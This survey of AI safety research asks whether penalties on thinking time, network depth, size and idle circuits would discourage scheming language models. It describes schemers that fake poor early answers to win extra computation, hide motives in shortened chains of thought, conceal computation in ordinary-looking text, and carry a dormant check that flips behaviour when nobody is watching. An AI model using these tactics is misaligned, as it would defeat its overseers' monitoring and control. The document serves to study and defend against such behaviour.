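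The 45-bit gap in the example exists because the honest program stores its objective and the simple deceptive program does not. In the comments on the post, the author points out that an honest program could also work out the objective as it runs, with a goal like "figure out what this environment wants and do it". This is Hubinger's Luther. Suppose this goal takes 8 bits and finding the objective takes 50,000 steps. The program would then be 1,008 bits long, take 1,050,000 steps, and beat the simple deceptive program at any speed penalty above 3/50,000 = 0.00006 bits per step. A commenter replied that "I want X" is still shorter than "I want to figure out what the environment wants", and that the answer depends on the language. If Hubinger is right that a reliable pointer is long, the honest program loses most of this advantage.

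Another commenter rejected the set-up because all three programs call the same search procedure, which is itself a goal-seeking program that training would have to produce. Belrose and Pope raise the same worry about goal slots. The author replied that the programs are simplified sketches, and that any model capable of scheming needs some minimum amount of machinery to which the comparison applies. This is a fairly good defence of the comparison between the honest and fast deceptive programs, since removing a test and a spare goal should save something in any design. It is a weaker defence of the comparison with the simple deceptive program, where the result depends on the sizes of parts that a real network may not have.

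### Which solution is cheaper in a real network?

Nobody can yet measure the description length of a trained network's goal, but researchers have measured how far training has to move a network's weights to produce different behaviours. The clearest example comes from emergent misalignment, in which a model trained further on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as insecure code, starts to behave badly in general. Turner, Soligo and colleagues report in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* that experts surveyed before the first results came out had not expected this.

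In a 2025 forum post, *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, Turner, Soligo and their co-authors asked why training produces the broad change rather than the narrow one. They trained a chat model on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice. It then gave bad advice on about 60 per cent of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40 per cent of general questions unrelated to medicine. To get a model that was bad only at medicine, they had to penalise any change in its answers on other subjects. The resulting model gave bad medical advice up to 65 per cent of the time and no misaligned answers to the general questions.

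They then compared the two solutions in three versions, from a single list of numbers added to the network's activations at one layer to a larger adjustment of that layer's weights. In each version they scaled the change up and down and measured the loss on the medical examples. The broad solution reached a lower loss, typically with a smaller change. The narrow solution got worse faster when the researchers added random noise. When they started from the narrow solution and kept training without the extra penalty, the model drifted back to the broad one.

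One of the researchers offered a possible explanation in the comments for why a model that is bad at everything fits medical examples better than a model that is bad only at medicine. The narrow model has to decide whether a question is medical, and confident mistakes add heavily to its loss. If it gives the expected answer a probability of 0.9 on nine questions, but fails to recognise the tenth as medical and gives the expected answer a probability of 0.001, its average loss is about 1.13 bits. A model that gives every expected answer a probability of 0.6 has an average loss of 0.74 bits. Another commenter doubted that a capable model would often fail to recognise a medical question, and the researchers had not tested the explanation.

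Scheming also depends on a condition, since a schemer behaves one way in training and another way once it detects signs that it is free. If conditions are hard to learn, that counts against the fast deceptive program, because training would penalise it heavily whenever it mistook training for deployment. A third commenter reported from experience that changing a model's general manner takes less data and training than teaching it an arbitrary rule, such as giving good answers only after a password. The simple deceptive program has no such rule to learn, because its goal stays the same and its behaviour changes only with its situation.

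The finding also gives some support to Carlsmith's view of goals. The chat model apparently already had a general notion of bad behaviour, and a small change made it act on that notion. If so small a change can turn an existing concept into a disposition, a complicated aim may need little more change than a simple one once the network understands both. But in this experiment, the solution that needed the smaller change was also the worse one, and it did not match what the examples literally showed.

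None of these models was a schemer. The researchers trained them on harmful answers, and the broad model misbehaved openly, with no sign of a hidden goal. The experiment also did not measure description length or speed. It measured the size of a weight change, which is not a number of bits and depends on the network that training started from. The broad and narrow models ran through the same layers, so the result does not show whether an honest model is faster.

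The effect may be less solid than it first looked. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reproduced emergent misalignment but found it highly sensitive to minor features of the training data. A handful of good examples seemed to realign a misaligned model almost at once, but much of this came from differences in response length. After the experimenters evened out the lengths, they could repeatedly make models misaligned and then aligned again. Measurements inside the network gave only limited evidence of a stable change. If response length can affect how easily a model moves between good and bad behaviour, a comparison of weight changes on one set of medical examples may partly reflect how the examples were written.

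## How could training charge a model for thinking time and depth?

To penalise thinking time, a developer first has to build a model whose thinking time can vary. Paul Colognese's *Deception?! I ain’t got time for that!* describes several ways to build one, starting with an idealised procedure and moving on to changes developers could make to real networks.

### Raising the budget until the model succeeds

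Colognese calls the idealised procedure computational annealing. The developer limits the average computation that a program may spend on the training tasks, starting with a limit so low that no program can do them. The developer searches all the programs within the limit, raises it slightly and searches again, stopping at the first program that performs well. If the limit rises slowly enough, this should be roughly the program that does the job with the least computation, and a program that also spends computation on plotting is less likely to be that one. To save time, the developer can raise the limit quickly until a good program is found, lower it until none is left, and then raise it slowly again.

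A limit on computation can select a model that no penalty would. In the earlier example with three candidate models, no value of λ selected the aligned model, because a slightly more accurate schemer won at low values and a crude model won at high ones. Suppose the developer instead raises the limit gradually and accepts the first model with a loss of 0.10 or less. The crude model comes within the limit at 40 units of computation, but its loss is too high. The aligned model passes at 100 units, so the search ends before the limit reaches the schemer's 104. The developer still has to choose the loss threshold, and a threshold of 0.095 would have selected the schemer.

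Nobody can search every program that uses a given amount of computation, so a practical version needs something simpler to count. Colognese suggests running the same network several times on one task and including each output in the next input, so the network can pass information from one run to the next. Total computation is the size of the network multiplied by the number of passes.

*The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* proposes the same procedure. The developer trains the network with a small number of passes per task, then adds a few at a time until it performs well. The number of passes stays fixed during each round of gradient descent. The argument uses the three programs from the previous section. Both deceptive programs do the honest program's useful work plus something extra, so if either can finish within the limit, the honest one can too. The limit should therefore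 stop rising before the simple deceptive program has time to work out what training rewards.

This depends on how finely the developer can raise the limit. The made-up honest program took 1,000,000 steps, the fast deceptive one 1,001,000 and the simple deceptive one 1,100,000. The number of passes each program needs depends on how many steps fit into a pass:

| Steps per pass | Fast honest | Fast deceptive | Simple deceptive |
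| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 100 | 101 | 110 |
| 250,000 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| 600,000 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

With 600,000 steps per pass, the limit that allows the honest program allows all three, and training could then favour the simple deceptive program because it has the shortest description. Colognese points out more generally that each extra pass through a large network adds a lot of computation, which may allow a misbehaving program before training has found an honest one. Carlsmith roughly estimates that scheming takes 0.1 per cent extra computation, and for a gap that small to show up reliably, each pass would have to be about a thousandth of the whole computation. But a network that is too small may be unable to learn the task, however many passes it gets.

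The procedure takes less computation than restarting with a larger network each time, because training continues with the same weights. Developers also have their own reason to keep the number of passes low, since with a fixed computing budget, more passes per task leave less for training on other tasks.

### Letting each task set its own time

A single limit for all tasks caps the maximum time, so a model can still waste time on easy ones. Colognese's next version trains a second model to predict the fewest passes each task needs, and gives the network only that many. Alternatively, the developer can penalise the average number of passes. Colognese notes that this resembles PonderNet, an existing method for networks that vary how long they compute.

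The number of passes is a whole number, so gradient descent can't lower it gradually from 3 to 2.99. One solution is for the network to output a probability of stopping after each pass. If p<sub>n</sub> is the probability that it stops after n passes and L<sub>n</sub> is its loss if it does, training can minimise the expected total:

Σ<sub>n</sub> p<sub>n</sub> × (L<sub>n</sub> + λn)

The probabilities can change by tiny amounts, so gradient descent can adjust them. Suppose a hard question gives a loss of 0.9 after one pass, 0.3 after two and 0.25 after three. With a penalty of λ = 0.1 per pass, the totals are 1.0, 0.5 and 0.55, so training pushes the network towards stopping after two passes. An easy question with losses of 0.1, 0.08 and 0.08 gives totals of 0.2, 0.28 and 0.38, so the network should learn to stop after one. A pass that a schemer used only for its own plans would add 0.1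 to the total without reducing the loss.

Early exits apply the same idea inside a network. A network normally answers only after its last layer, but the developer can attach outputs to some or all of the earlier layers and change the loss to penalise later answers more. Computation can then increase by one layer at a time instead of one full pass. Colognese thinks that developers could add early exits to any training set-up with slight overhead, whereas repeated passes require a smaller network than they would otherwise use. Developers have to decide how much more to penalise later answers. If the difference is too small, it has no effect, and if it is too large, the network may avoid computation that a task needs. He suggests starting with a large difference and reducing it until performance is good enough.

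These schemes measure how much time a task needs by watching the model do it, so a model that is already a schemer could distort the measurement. Colognese gives the example of a network that leaves one key detail until it has worked out everything else, which makes its early answers poor and gets it more time. With early exits, every poor early answer raises the schemer's loss, and gradient descent will bring the detail forward if small changes to the weights can do it. The tactic is probably safer for the schemer when a separate predictor model sets the number of passes. If a task needs three passes and the schemer always fails until the fifth, the predictor learns to allow five, which gives the schemer two spare passes without penalty. Colognese advises training the predictor offline so that the schemer can't manipulate it, but the predictor still needs examples of how long tasks take,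 and some trustworthy model has to supply them.

Memory that lasts from one task to the next also weakens a speed penalty. A model that spends 80 steps planning once, saves the result and reuses it on 1,000 tasks averages only 0.08 planning steps per task. *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* concludes that this kind of memory may leave no effective speed prior, and recommends avoiding such memory.

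None of these 2022 proposals included an experiment on a scheming model. A December 2022 survey, *getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022*, cautioned that many of the arguments lacked formal proofs and that it was unclear how directly they applied to neural networks.

### When thinking is text

Reasoning models have since turned repeated passes into ordinary practice. Such a model writes out its thinking, called a chain of thought, before it answers. It produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, with one pass through the network for each token, and reads everything it has written so far before producing the next. The length of the text is therefore the number of passes. Reinforcement learning can charge for it with a reward such as

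reward = 1 if the answer is correct, otherwise 0, minus λ × number of tokens

*Selective Latent Thinking* (2026) reports the results of training Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model, with this reward at λ = 0.005. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the average response fell from 78.4 tokens to 29.4 within 50 training steps, and accuracy fell from 53.9 to 35.6 per cent. Accuracy also fell on three other sets of maths problems.

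Training increased the average reward from 0.539 − 0.005 × 78.4 = 0.147 before the penalty to 0.356 − 0.005 × 29.4 = 0.209 afterwards, even though the model got a third fewer answers right. The two versions would have had the same average reward at a λ of about 0.0037. As in the earlier example, the crude model scored higher because the penalty on computation was too large. The responses were also short to begin with, so there may have been little to cut except useful reasoning.

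Length penalties often reduce accuracy, but this loss is avoidable. *Entropy-Guided Reasoning Compression* (2025) attributes it to a conflict within training. Shortening the reasoning makes the model's output less varied, but improving at hard problems requires the model to try varied approaches. The paper therefore separates the two aims into different training stages.

Other researchers make the penalty more selective. *Reinforcement Learning for Chain of Thought Compression with One-Domain-to-All Generalization* (2026) penalises length only on problems the model has already mastered. This shortened responses by 20 to 40 per cent with comparable or better accuracy, and models trained to be brief in one subject, such as maths, became briefer in others too. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) divides the reasoning into steps, estimates how much each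 one raises the probability the model gives to the correct answer, and applies most of the penalty to the steps that raise it little. Reasoning became 64.3 per cent shorter on average, and accuracy rose by 5.7 per cent relative to the original model.

This kind of penalty would fall heavily on any thoughts about training that a schemer wrote down, because they bring the model no closer to the right answer. It is closer to the aim of the 2022 proposals than a flat penalty on every token, but it also gives the model a reason to have those thoughts without writing them down.

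Colognese's predictor also has a modern parallel. *ExpThink* (2026) describes training a reasoning model for about 55 steps while recording the shortest correct response it had produced so far for each problem. The average response shrank only from about 8,000 tokens to 6,300, but the average of the shortest correct responses fell from about 5,500 to 1,000. The model could often solve problems with far less text than it normally used, but ordinary training discards this information after each update. The shortest correct response is an estimate of the thinking a problem needs, although it will be too low whenever the model guessed correctly, and a schemer could make it too high by never producing a short correct response.

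### Does the remaining text still show how the model decided?

Developers and safety researchers read chains of thought to see what a model is doing, so a penalty that shortens them could remove evidence. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes legibility, which is whether a person can follow the text, from coverage, which is whether it contains all the reasoning a person would need to reach the same output. A length penalty could reduce coverage even if every sentence stayed legible.

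Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, tested this on three models with four to eight billion parameters: Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Olmo3-7B-Think. They trained each model on 2,223 competition maths problems with three kinds of pressure:

- ThinkPrune cuts off any response that reaches a fixed length and marks what is left. A response already under the limit gains nothing by being shorter.
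- L1 puts a target length in the prompt and lowers the reward in proportion to the distance from the target, in either direction.
- The group length penalty compares several responses to the same problem. The shortest correct one gets the largest bonus and the longest gets the largest deduction. A wrong response can lose reward for being long but never gains any for being short.

For example, four correct responses of 200, 400, 600 and 1,000 tokens would have length scores of 0.5, 0.25, 0 and −0.5. The method multiplies each score by a fixed weight and adds the result to the reward.

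The three methods would put different pressure on a schemer. ThinkPrune limits maximum time, so a schemer could still use the spare time on easy problems to plan. L1 penalises a model for finishing early, so it doesn't discourage spare thinking below the target. Only the group penalty consistently favours the shorter of two correct responses.

Lewis-Lim and colleagues first measured faithfulness, meaning how well the chain of thought reflects the way the model makes its decisions. They showed another model a question and the trained model's answer, then asked it to predict the trained model's answer to a similar question, with and without access to the original reasoning. The score is

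(a<sub>with</sub> − a<sub>without</sub>) / (1 − a<sub>without</sub>)

where a is the share of correct predictions. If the reasoning raises accuracy from 70 to 80 per cent, the score is 0.1/0.3, or about 33 per cent.

Counting L1's three target lengths separately, Lewis-Lim and colleagues tested five settings on each of three models. Faithfulness fell significantly in 11 of the 15 cases. L1 shortened Olmo3-7B's reasoning by about 70 per cent and cut its faithfulness score from 38.4 to about 21 per cent. But the group penalty shortened Qwen3-8B's reasoning by 65 per cent while its score rose from 29.8 to 33.1 per cent, and ThinkPrune shortened two models' reasoning without any loss of faithfulness.

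Most of the damage came from the models becoming less consistent. If a model gives different answers to the same question on different attempts, no explanation can make it predictable. In a task about diabetes, the original Olmo3-7B answered "yes" for every patient with a diabetic glucose level and "no" for 99 per cent of the others. After L1 training with a medium budget, it answered "yes" in 91 per cent of attempts for diabetic patients, about half for prediabetic patients and a quarter for those with normal glucose. The score on this task fell from 76.7 to 11.8 per cent, even though the model's reasoning still correctly named glucose as the main factor.

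The second test was closer to catching a hidden motive. The researchers added something to the prompt that could sway the answer, such as evidence of the user's political views, and asked a monitor that saw only the reasoning whether the addition had affected the answer. They adapted the test from *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan et al., 2025) and scored the monitor from 0 to 1 on how well it caught real influence without raising false alarms. When the addition was evidence of the user's views, the monitor's score for each trained model was at most 0.08 lower than for its original, even with reasoning up to 70 per cent shorter. The trained models kept mentioning the user's views, which takes only a sentence.

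They were less open about misleading medical hints, such as a claim that most colleagues favour a particular wrong answer. Most trained models' scores fell by 0.1 or less, but under the tightest L1 budget of 512 tokens all three fell by more than 0.2, with Qwen3-4B dropping from 0.87 to 0.62. When Qwen3-8B gave the suggested answer, the monitor judged that the model had ignored the hint in 40 per cent of responses, up from 6 per cent before training. Qwen3-4B more often mentioned the hint as support for a medical argument, as if it had reached the answer independently. The loss depended much more on how far the reasoning had shortened from the original model's than on its final length. Olmo3-7B wrote more under the tightest budget than Qwen3-8B did after ThinkPrune, but scored 0.49 against 0.83.

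Lewis-Lim and colleagues summarise earlier results, which are also mixed. MacDermott and colleagues (2025) found that a penalty on word count had no consistent effect on monitors, though some models learned to cheat while reasoning in Chinese. Kaufmann and colleagues (2026) predicted that length penalties would make reasoning harder to monitor and confirmed this in toy tasks.

These tests concern influences that the models had no particular reason to hide. A scheming model would have a reason to hide its motives, and pressure to be brief would give it an innocent explanation for leaving them out. Emmons and colleagues note a similar limit to their own measure, which covers how readable reasoning is by default and does not replace stress tests with deliberately evasive models.

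Training a model to reason more briefly can also change its behaviour beyond the reasoning text. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?*, ran safety tests on models before and after their reasoning was shortened. L1 training on Qwen3-8B lowered its rate of refusing harmful requests from 68.8 per cent to about 58 per cent, and raised the rate at which it completed harmful multi-step tasks from 55.5 to about 61 per cent. The same training improved its scores on multilingual questions and its ability to recognise questions that the provided text did not answer. The effects varied by model and method. On a much smaller model, L1 barely changed refusals but made the model worse at recognising unanswerable questions. A training method that takes safety into account shortened reasoning by 19.3 per cent with much smaller losses. Shorter reasoning therefore does not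 have to make a model less safe, but a developer who checks only accuracy and length could miss a decline in safety.

### Limiting what a model can plan without writing

A penalty on the text a model writes has less effect on a model that can do the same reasoning without writing. How much reasoning it can do that way depends on its depth. Most current language models are transformers, which process each token through a fixed stack of layers. Each layer can use the results of the layer below, so the number of layers limits how many steps the model can do in sequence. To continue a chain of reasoning beyond that limit, the model has to write a token and read it back on the next pass.

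Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) made this measurable in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*. They treat the network as a circuit whose gates each perform one simple operation on at most two numbers. Adding n numbers then takes about log<sub>2</sub> n steps, because gates can add them in pairs, as in the parity tree. They define the network's depth as the length of the longest path through the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that computes the same function. Without the size limit, a lookup table could make almost any computation look shallow.

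A small network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each and one output has a depth of 9. The first layer takes 2 steps, one to multiply and one to apply the function that turns negative numbers into zero. The second takes 4 steps, one to multiply, two to add four numbers and one to apply the function again. The output takes 3 steps, one to multiply and two to add four numbers.

Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest such path that does not pass through anything a person can read. In an ordinary language model every token is readable, so the measure covers only the work between one token and the next. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate upper limits of 4,490 for the smallest of Google's Gemma 3 models and 11,662 for the largest. The true depths could be lower, because nobody can check every possible circuit for a shallower one.

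At Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, give an approximate formula for standard transformers:

depth ≈ L × (4⌈log<sub>2</sub> d⌉ + ⌈log<sub>2</sub> S⌉ + 17)

L is the number of layers, d is the number of values the network holds for each token, S is the text length in tokens, and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. With 60 layers, d = 4,096 and S = 131,072, the depth is 60 × (48 + 17 + 17) = 4,920. Doubling the text length adds only 60 to the depth, while doubling the number of layers doubles it. Depth has grown slowly because developers have made models more capable mainly by other means, including longer written reasoning. No open model that reasons in text has a depth above 17,000 by this measure.

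A developer therefore sets this limit by choosing the network's design before training, without adding a term to the loss. A length penalty doesn't affect the measure. Sheffield and colleagues count a token as readable if the model learned to produce it by imitating human material, if the model's outputs include no new kinds of token, and if nobody has retrained it to use tokens as a code for some other kind of data. Even a heavy length penalty breaks none of these conditions, even if the text becomes hard to follow. Training a model to fold several written steps into one pass doesn't change the measure either. The model then does more reasoning without writing it down, but within the same limit.

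Designs that carry unreadable information forward can raise the limit enormously:

- A looped transformer runs the same layers several times before it produces a token. Two loops of 60 layers are about as deep as one stack of 120, but a developer can easily add more loops.
- In a latent reasoning model, the network passes its internal numbers to the next step instead of a token. Its depth is the depth of one pass multiplied by the number of steps, so 1,000 steps at the depth of the smallest Gemma 3 model would come to about 4.5 million.
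- If a model can store unreadable memories and build on them later, nothing in the network's design limits its depth.

Colognese's extra passes each add to the opaque depth if the network's notes to itself are internal numbers, but not if they are ordinary text.

A model's measured depth can depend heavily on whether its intermediate steps count as readable. DiffusionGemma, for example, drafts a whole stretch of text and then revises it repeatedly. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) puts its depth at 608,016 if nobody can interpret the intermediate drafts, which is 28.6 times the depth of the matching ordinary Gemma model. If the drafts are readable, the depth is 23,571, or 1.1 times that of the ordinary model.

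Frontier models may already be getting deeper. The reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is substantially harder to monitor than that of its predecessors. Sheffield and colleagues say the cause is unclear but that the public evidence is consistent with a deeper design, and some reports suggest a looped transformer. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has said that Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. OpenAI's models just before Astra may have been shallower than GPT-4, so Sheffield and colleagues think Astra could be two or three times as deep as those models. They acknowledge that their measure of depth has a flaw, because it gives the open model DeepSeek-V4-Pro a high depth for long chains of very small calculations that they don't consider worrying.

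A limit on depth restricts how far a schemer can plan without writing out its reasoning, but it does not favour honest goals, because an aligned model and a schemer of the same design have the same depth. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that, under widely believed conjectures, shallow circuits cannot solve some problems that longer computations solve easily, including a standard form of planning over many steps. A network of limited depth should therefore struggle to do much planning in one pass. But deciding to play along may need little planning. Carlsmith estimated that ten steps could be enough, which would probably fit within a single pass of any of these models.

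Plans that don't fit within a model's depth have to go through its text, but they may not be recognisable there. In principle, a transformer can hide a computation in ordinary-looking text so well that no monitor can detect it, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect that training a model specifically to do this would eventually work. A shallow model might also learn to hide computations by imitating a deeper one. Sheffield and colleagues find this possibility especially worrying and suggest that companies disclose when they train a model on the outputs of a much deeper one.

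## How could training charge for size and for unused parts?

A schemer may contain parts that do nothing during training, such as a check for whether training is over. An idle part adds no text to the model's reasoning and may not add depth, so neither a length penalty nor a depth limit discourages it. A developer could instead penalise the size of the whole network, or idle parts specifically.

### Growing a network until it succeeds

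The crudest way to penalise size is to train a small network, then train slightly larger ones from scratch until one performs well. The first network to succeed should have little capacity left over for scheming. In *Deception?! I ain’t got time for that!*, Colognese calls this procedure "clearly doomed", because the developer has to pay for every failed attempt.

The total computation depends on how precisely the developer wants to find the smallest size that works. Suppose the computation needed for training is proportional to the size of the network. If each network is 10 per cent larger than the last, all the attempts together take up to 11 times as much computation as the final one. If each is 0.1 per cent larger, which is Carlsmith's rough estimate of the extra computation a schemer needs, they take up to 1,000 times as much. The developer could search more efficiently by doubling the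 size until a network succeeds, then repeatedly halving the gap between the largest failure and the smallest success. This would reach the same precision with the computation of about 11 full runs, which is still far too much for a large model. Two runs at the same size also give slightly different results, which would probably hide a difference of 0.1 per cent.

Colognese adds that the procedure may stop at a bad size. Double descent also happens as networks grow, and error on new data peaks around the size at which they can only just fit the training data. The first network to succeed may well be near that peak.

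A network can also change size within a single training run. In *Nonparametric Neural Networks*, Philipp and Carbonell (2017) searched over all possible network sizes during training and proved that this is sound if a penalty on the weights limits growth. A new unit then lasts only if it lowers the loss by more than it adds to the penalty. This avoids retraining, but one run of gradient descent may settle on a larger network than the task needs.

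### Keeping most weights at zero

Another option is to start with a large network and let it keep only a few of its connections. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small language models on Python code this way in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). After every training step, they kept the weights furthest from zero in each matrix and set the rest to zero. Suppose a matrix may keep two of its four weights, and a step changes them from (0.9, −0.5, 0, 0) to (0.8, −0.1, 0.3, 0). The method keeps 0.8 and 0.3 and sets −0.1 to zero. A connection that was zero can therefore return if training moves its weight far enough from zero. The network starts with all its weights in use, and the number allowed usually shrinks over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 ends up nonzero.

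This is a fixed budget, so the developer chooses how many connections to allow instead of choosing λ. But the next stage, in which Gao and colleagues find the part of the network that does a particular task, uses a penalty of the familiar form. They wrote 20 simple tasks that each offer two continuations, such as closing a piece of quoted text with a single or a double quotation mark. They then attach a switch to every node, which is a neuron or a channel through which a layer reads or writes. If a switch is off, the node stays frozen at its average value over the training data. With the network's weights fixed, they train the switches to minimise

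task loss + λ × number of nodes left on

and adjust the result until it just reaches a chosen task loss. The remaining nodes and the connections between them are the circuit for that task.

Gao and colleagues compared a sparse model with a dense one that predicted Python code about equally well. The sparse model's circuits were roughly 16 times smaller at any given task loss. Its circuit for closing quotations has 12 nodes and nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, another records which type it is, and a later layer copies the type to the end of the text. Switching off only the circuits' nodes badly damaged the model's performance on the tasks, so the model depended on them.

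A circuit this small lets a person predict mistakes. To decide whether to close one list or two, a model averages a signal for open brackets over all the text so far. Gao and colleagues reasoned that a stray bracket in a comment would cause mistakes, and that a very long list would too, by diluting the signal. They tested both on the full model, and both caused mistakes.

If the total number of weights stays the same, allowing fewer nonzero ones gives smaller circuits but a less capable model. If the number of nonzero weights stays the same and the total grows, the circuits get smaller and the model becomes more capable, because training has more places to put each connection. Description length rises slightly, because naming one position among two billion takes about 31 bits, compared with about 30 for one among a billion. Gao and colleagues could not keep the circuits readable beyond tens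 of millions of nonzero weights, and according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, this remains difficult.

The larger obstacle is that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability. Graphics chips are built to multiply solid blocks of numbers. By Gao and colleagues' figures, one common chip, the H100, does about 989 trillion operations a second on such blocks and about 60 trillion on everything else. Scattered nonzero weights don't form solid blocks, so a model with very few connections can be very slow. They conclude that nobody is likely to build a frontier model this way. In a forum post, *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Gao calls the extra computation "terrible" but values the method because it guarantees that no stray weights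 complicate the circuits.

Sparse training doesn't always take this much computation. *When Data Is Scarce* (2026) reports that, when training data are limited, sparse models can match the accuracy of dense ones with roughly eight to ten times fewer arithmetic operations. The time saved may be proportionally smaller on chips that work best on dense blocks of numbers.

### Would a sparse model reveal a hidden check?

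Gao and colleagues tested whether sparse models are easier to understand, not whether they are less deceptive. They mention deception only as a subject for later work, in which researchers might train a sparse copy of a large model on a narrow set of inputs. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, commenting on leogao's forum post about the paper (2025), asked how the method would scale, since the circuitry behind a model's high-level goals presumably involves far more than two neurons and two channels.

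These circuits could also miss a dormant check, because the method keeps only the nodes that a task needs. If a check never affects the answers on the task's inputs, freezing its nodes at their average values doesn't change those answers and lowers the penalty by λ for each node. The circuit would then leave out the check, even though the model still had it. Finding it would require examining the connections that the circuit omits. The four main components of the quotation circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, of which the circuit uses nine. The components that count brackets have 283 such connections.

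*Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) gives a second reason for caution. Drori trained two-layer models on simple stories and confirmed that sparse models usually have smaller circuits. But the extraction method could also find circuits for things the model did not do. When asked for a circuit that predicted "when" after a woman's name and "is" after a man's, the method found one with about 30 nodes that was right more than 95 per cent of the time. The sensible task of predicting "she" or "he" took about 10 nodes.

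Another of Drori's tests used sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him". The full model chose correctly between "him" and "her" 89 per cent of the time when the two names had different genders, and 81 per cent when they had the same gender. Drori ran the extraction 100 times using only sentences with different genders, and 77 runs gave a circuit that did well on them. Many of these circuits chose the pronoun of the opposite gender to the second name, so they failed when both people had the same gender. The circuits differed from the model on inputs outside the set used for extraction, which is also where a schemer would differ from an aligned model. Drori blames the extraction method rather than sparse training. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) examines the same concern in larger models, which have 416 million parameters and were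 trained to write steps of computer-checked proofs at five levels of sparsity.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, study weights without choosing a task in advance. They delete one weight at a time, record where the model's predictions change, and have a language model write a short rule for when the weight matters. They keep the rule only if it also holds on new text. In two sparse models, 15 per cent and 9.6 per cent of the nonzero weights had a rule that passed, compared with 1.5 per cent and 0.4 per cent in two dense models. Even in the sparse models, most weights still have no reliable rule. Deleting a weight from a dormant check would change nothing on ordinary text, so that weight would be hard to tell apart from the other unexplained ones.

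Developers can also limit how many neurons are active at once, which takes much less computation than limiting connections. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained a small model on children's stories in which only eight of the 8,192 neurons in each layer could be active for each token. Another language model wrote a description of each neuron and used it to predict when the neuron would be active. Its predictions were right 86.6 per cent of the time, compared with 60.5 per cent for a dense model with the same loss and 50 per cent for guessing. Cutting the number of active neurons from 64 to eight without raising the loss required layers only about 2.3 times as wide. *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (2026) reports that a mild penalty on neuron activity caused essentially no loss of performance in a model with 1.5 billion parameters.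 But a neuron that never fires in training adds nothing to such a penalty, so the penalty would not discourage a check that stays dormant during training.

### Penalising gates that never change

A training trace prior instead penalises gates whose outputs hardly ever change during training, which a developer can find by recording every gate's output. Adam Jermyn proposed it in *Training Trace Priors* (2022). A follow-up, *Training Trace Priors and Speed Priors*, explains that a deceptive model has to decide whether to defect. In the simplest case, this decision is a gate that always outputs 0 in training and 1 in deployment, so the prior would penalise it.

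Suppose a circuit has to output a XOR b. Two more input bits describe its situation: u is 1 if the model has internet access, and v is 1 if nobody is watching. Training includes inputs with internet access and inputs with nobody watching, but none with both. With every combination of a and b, this makes 12 training inputs. An aligned circuit needs one gate. A schemer could use three:

- answer = a XOR b
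- check = u AND v
- output = answer XOR check

The check gate is 0 on all 12 training inputs, so the output is correct on all of them. When u and v are both 1, the gate turns on and reverses the answer.

Write p for the fraction of training inputs on which a gate outputs 1. Jermyn multiplies a circuit's probability by e<sup>−C</sup>, where C adds up

p<sup>m</sup> + (1 − p)<sup>m</sup>

over all the gates. With m = 20, a gate that is 1 half the time adds about 0.000002, and a gate that never changes adds 1. The check gate therefore multiplies the schemer's probability by 1/e, or about 0.37, which is like making its description 1.4 bits longer. A size penalty would also count against the schemer's two extra gates, but it charges as much for a useful gate as for an idle one. Like a pure time penalty, the trace prior still needs a separate penalty on size or length for its probabilities to add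 up to 1.

### Rare but useful parts

A penalty on idle gates also penalises parts that are useful but rarely needed. Jermyn's first version rewarded each gate for its entropy, which is highest when the gate is 1 half the time. He noticed that this would discourage a model from having separate circuits for recognising cats and dogs if dogs were rare. A gate that is 1 on 1 per cent of inputs gets only 8 per cent of the maximum reward, and a gate that never changes gets nothing. Jermyn worried that a model under pressure to perform well might scramble its calculations to satisfy the prior.

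He therefore preferred the formula above, which with a larger m penalises only gates that almost never change. At m = 20 the dog gate still adds 0.82, but at m = 500 it adds only 0.007, while a gate that never changes still adds 1. In the comments he said the aim was for each gate to output 1 at least q times and 0 at least q times over the last N training inputs, where q is much smaller than N. He suggested that m should grow with the logarithm of N/q, but this appears to make m too small. If N is a million and q is 100, the logarithm is about 9, and a gate that is 1 on 100 inputs would still add 0.999. For that gate to add almost nothing, m has to be several times N/q, or around 50,000. Even then, a part that the model needs only in an emergency that never occurred in training would count as idle.

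Applying the rule to a neural network is harder than applying it to a circuit. Running the network N extra times for each training input would multiply the computation by about N. Jermyn suggested a method that needs less computation, which is to strengthen the weights leading out of a neuron the first q times it is active and the first q times it is inactive. A commenter pointed out that gradient descent starts from a random network, whose neurons are not balanced in the way the prior wants, so a strong penalty would interfere with ordinary learning. By the time the network had learned anything, it would already satisfy the penalty, which would then be no higher for a schemer than for an aligned model. Jermyn said that this objection applied mainly to the entropy version, but he agreed that it is hard to turn a preference over circuits into a training penalty for networks.

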